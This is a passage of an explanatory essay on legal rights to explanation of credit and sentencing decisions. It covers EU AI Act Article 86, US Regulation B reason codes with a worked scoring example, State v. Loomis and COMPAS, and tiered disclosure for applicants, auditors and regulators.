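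Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little for someone refused by a fully automated system. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, argues that its practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for the article, is more hopeful. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) maintains that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 doesn't mention challenging a decision, and its phrase "main elements" could mean anything from a single phrase to a full set of reasons.

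Article 86 has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in an Austrian government guide, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025). In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus. The amended timetable in Osborne Clarke's document delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it.

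The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 before then. An applicant could answer that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The reasons for the delay seem to support the applicant's argument. The EU's legislators explain in the Omnibus, available on EUR-Lex, that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready for the obligations in those three sections. A bank doesn't need a technical standard to tell someone why it refused a loan. But the amended Act doesn't resolve the conflict, and a court may have to.

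### Principal reasons in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The official commentary on the regulation adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can be sufficient to give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how long would have been enough.

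A lender with a complex model can produce these reasons from feature attributions. It combines closely related features, ranks those that lowered the score and replaces the top few with standard phrases, known as reason codes. For the woman whose debts and short time in her job lowered her score, the letter might read "excessive obligations in relation to income; length of employment". It would omit the numbers, the reference applicant and the fact that her income had raised her score.

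The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use a model so complex that they can't give accurate and specific reasons. It noted that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. In 2023 it added that lenders may not choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form if the real reason is something else.

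The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it remains even if the Bureau withdraws the circulars, which it can do at any time. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, so anyone who wants to rely on either circular should first check that it is still in force.

### True reasons that don't lead to a loan

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 50 points. It subtracts one point for each 1,000 they owe, adds one for each 1,000 they have saved, and adds two for each year in their job, up to ten. It lends to anyone with at least 60 points. A man who owes 12,000, has saved 10,000 and has been in his job for a year gets 50 − 12 + 10 + 2 = 50 points, so the lender refuses him.

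The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways for a lender to choose the reasons it gives. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | His points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | −12 | −5 | −13 |
| Savings | +10 | +7 | +3 |
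| Time in the job | +2 | +8 | +6 |
| Total, including the first 50 | 50 | 60 | 46 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 7 points behind on debts and 6 behind on time in the job, so a letter based on that comparison gives both as reasons. A letter comparing him with all applicants would be equally true but would leave out his debts, because he is behind that group only on time in the job.

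Suppose he receives the first letter and follows it. He uses his savings to pay off 10,000 of his debts, which gains him 10 points for lower debt and loses him 10 for lower savings. He then stays in his job until he has been there for five years, but saves nothing in that time. He now has 50 − 2 + 0 + 10 = 58 points, and the lender refuses him again, although he does better on both of the original reasons than the average person who just passed. The second letter would give his lack of savings as the reason. The first letter didn't mention savings because they had counted in his favour.

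This model is very simple. Its features don't interact, and SHAP and integrated gradients would both give exactly the differences in the table. He used the letter as a plan, which failed because the letter only gave reasons for one decision. A counterfactual would have been more useful. If he had owed 2,000 and kept his savings, he would have had exactly 60 points, so he needed to repay the debt out of his income. The lender could have told him this, but the rule on principal reasons doesn't require it.

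### A secret score in a criminal court

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider a risk score whose formula was secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't challenge their accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated them.

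The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score came largely from public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check those for errors. The judge had also given other reasons for the sentence. But the court said that judges may not use such scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in a sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry written warnings, including that the maker keeps the weights secret and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders.

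Checking the inputs is useful but limited. Glenn Rodríguez, for example, couldn't show that the mistake on his COMPAS form mattered. The warnings are limited in a similar way, because a judge can learn from them that a score may be unreliable but not whether it is unreliable for a particular defendant. It is also hard to see how a judge can consider a score without letting it affect the length of the sentence. The EU's Court required more for a phone contract than the Wisconsin court did for a prison sentence, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GDPR contains an explicit right to information about the logic of a decision, while Loomis had to rely on a general guarantee of due process.

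### What applicants, auditors and regulators need

A single document could hardly serve everyone with a legitimate interest in the bank's network, because the woman applying for a loan, an auditor looking for racial bias and a regulator deciding whether to fine the bank have different questions.

| Reader | What they want to find out | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether her data are right, whether she can contest the decision and what would change it | Her data, the main reasons and several counterfactuals that she could act on |
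| Auditor | Whether the network has faults that individual cases don't reveal | Past decisions, training records and the ability to run the network on any input |
| Regulator | Whether the bank obeys the law and whether its letters are true | The auditor's findings, the error rates of the explanations and the power to demand anything else |

Tiered disclosure would let the bank give each of these readers what they need. Gilpin and colleagues propose explanations at several levels of detail, with rules about who may see which level. This would avoid sending applicants a formula they can't use, and it would protect trade secrets and other people's data. The GDPR already provides some of what this requires. Data protection authorities can demand all the information they need from a company, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy. The Court of Justice in effect created a confidential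 tier above the applicant's by sending disputed secrets to an authority or a court.

One objection is that this moves the work to institutions that may not be able to do it. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, expects the ruling to add to the burden on supervisory authorities and to raise questions about when and how companies should consult them. Delay is also a serious problem, because few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for years. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the Court's judgment, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

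Another objection is that the person with the most at stake gets the least information. An applicant knows things about her own life that a regulator doesn't, and might notice a mistake that an expert would miss. Courts could partly solve this by letting her lawyer or an expert of her choice see the secret material in confidence. EU law has a similar rule for disputes about stolen trade secrets, where a court can restrict who sees a document but must include at least one person from each side, along with the lawyers. Confidential access would help people who can afford a lawyer. For prison sentences, there is a good case for having no secret tier, since a short public scoring system may predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

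Companies also worry that applicants who know the rules will game them. This is a reason to withhold the details of fraud detection, but it is a weaker reason to withhold those of lending decisions. An applicant who raises her score by paying off her debts has probably become a better borrower. If she can also raise it by changing something unrelated to repayment, the score has a flaw that the bank should want to find.

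The most serious risk is that the tiers won't match. A company could give its regulator an accurate account of the model and send applicants letters that sound reasonable but have little to do with the model. An applicant can't detect this from her letter, so somebody with access to the model has to check. A regulator could pick 300 refusal letters at random and run the model to see whether each counterfactual leads to an approval. If they all did, the regulator could be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the letters contained false counterfactuals. It could also compare the score in each letter with the one the company had given its client, which would have exposed the discrepancy in CK's case if the Vienna court is right about the facts.
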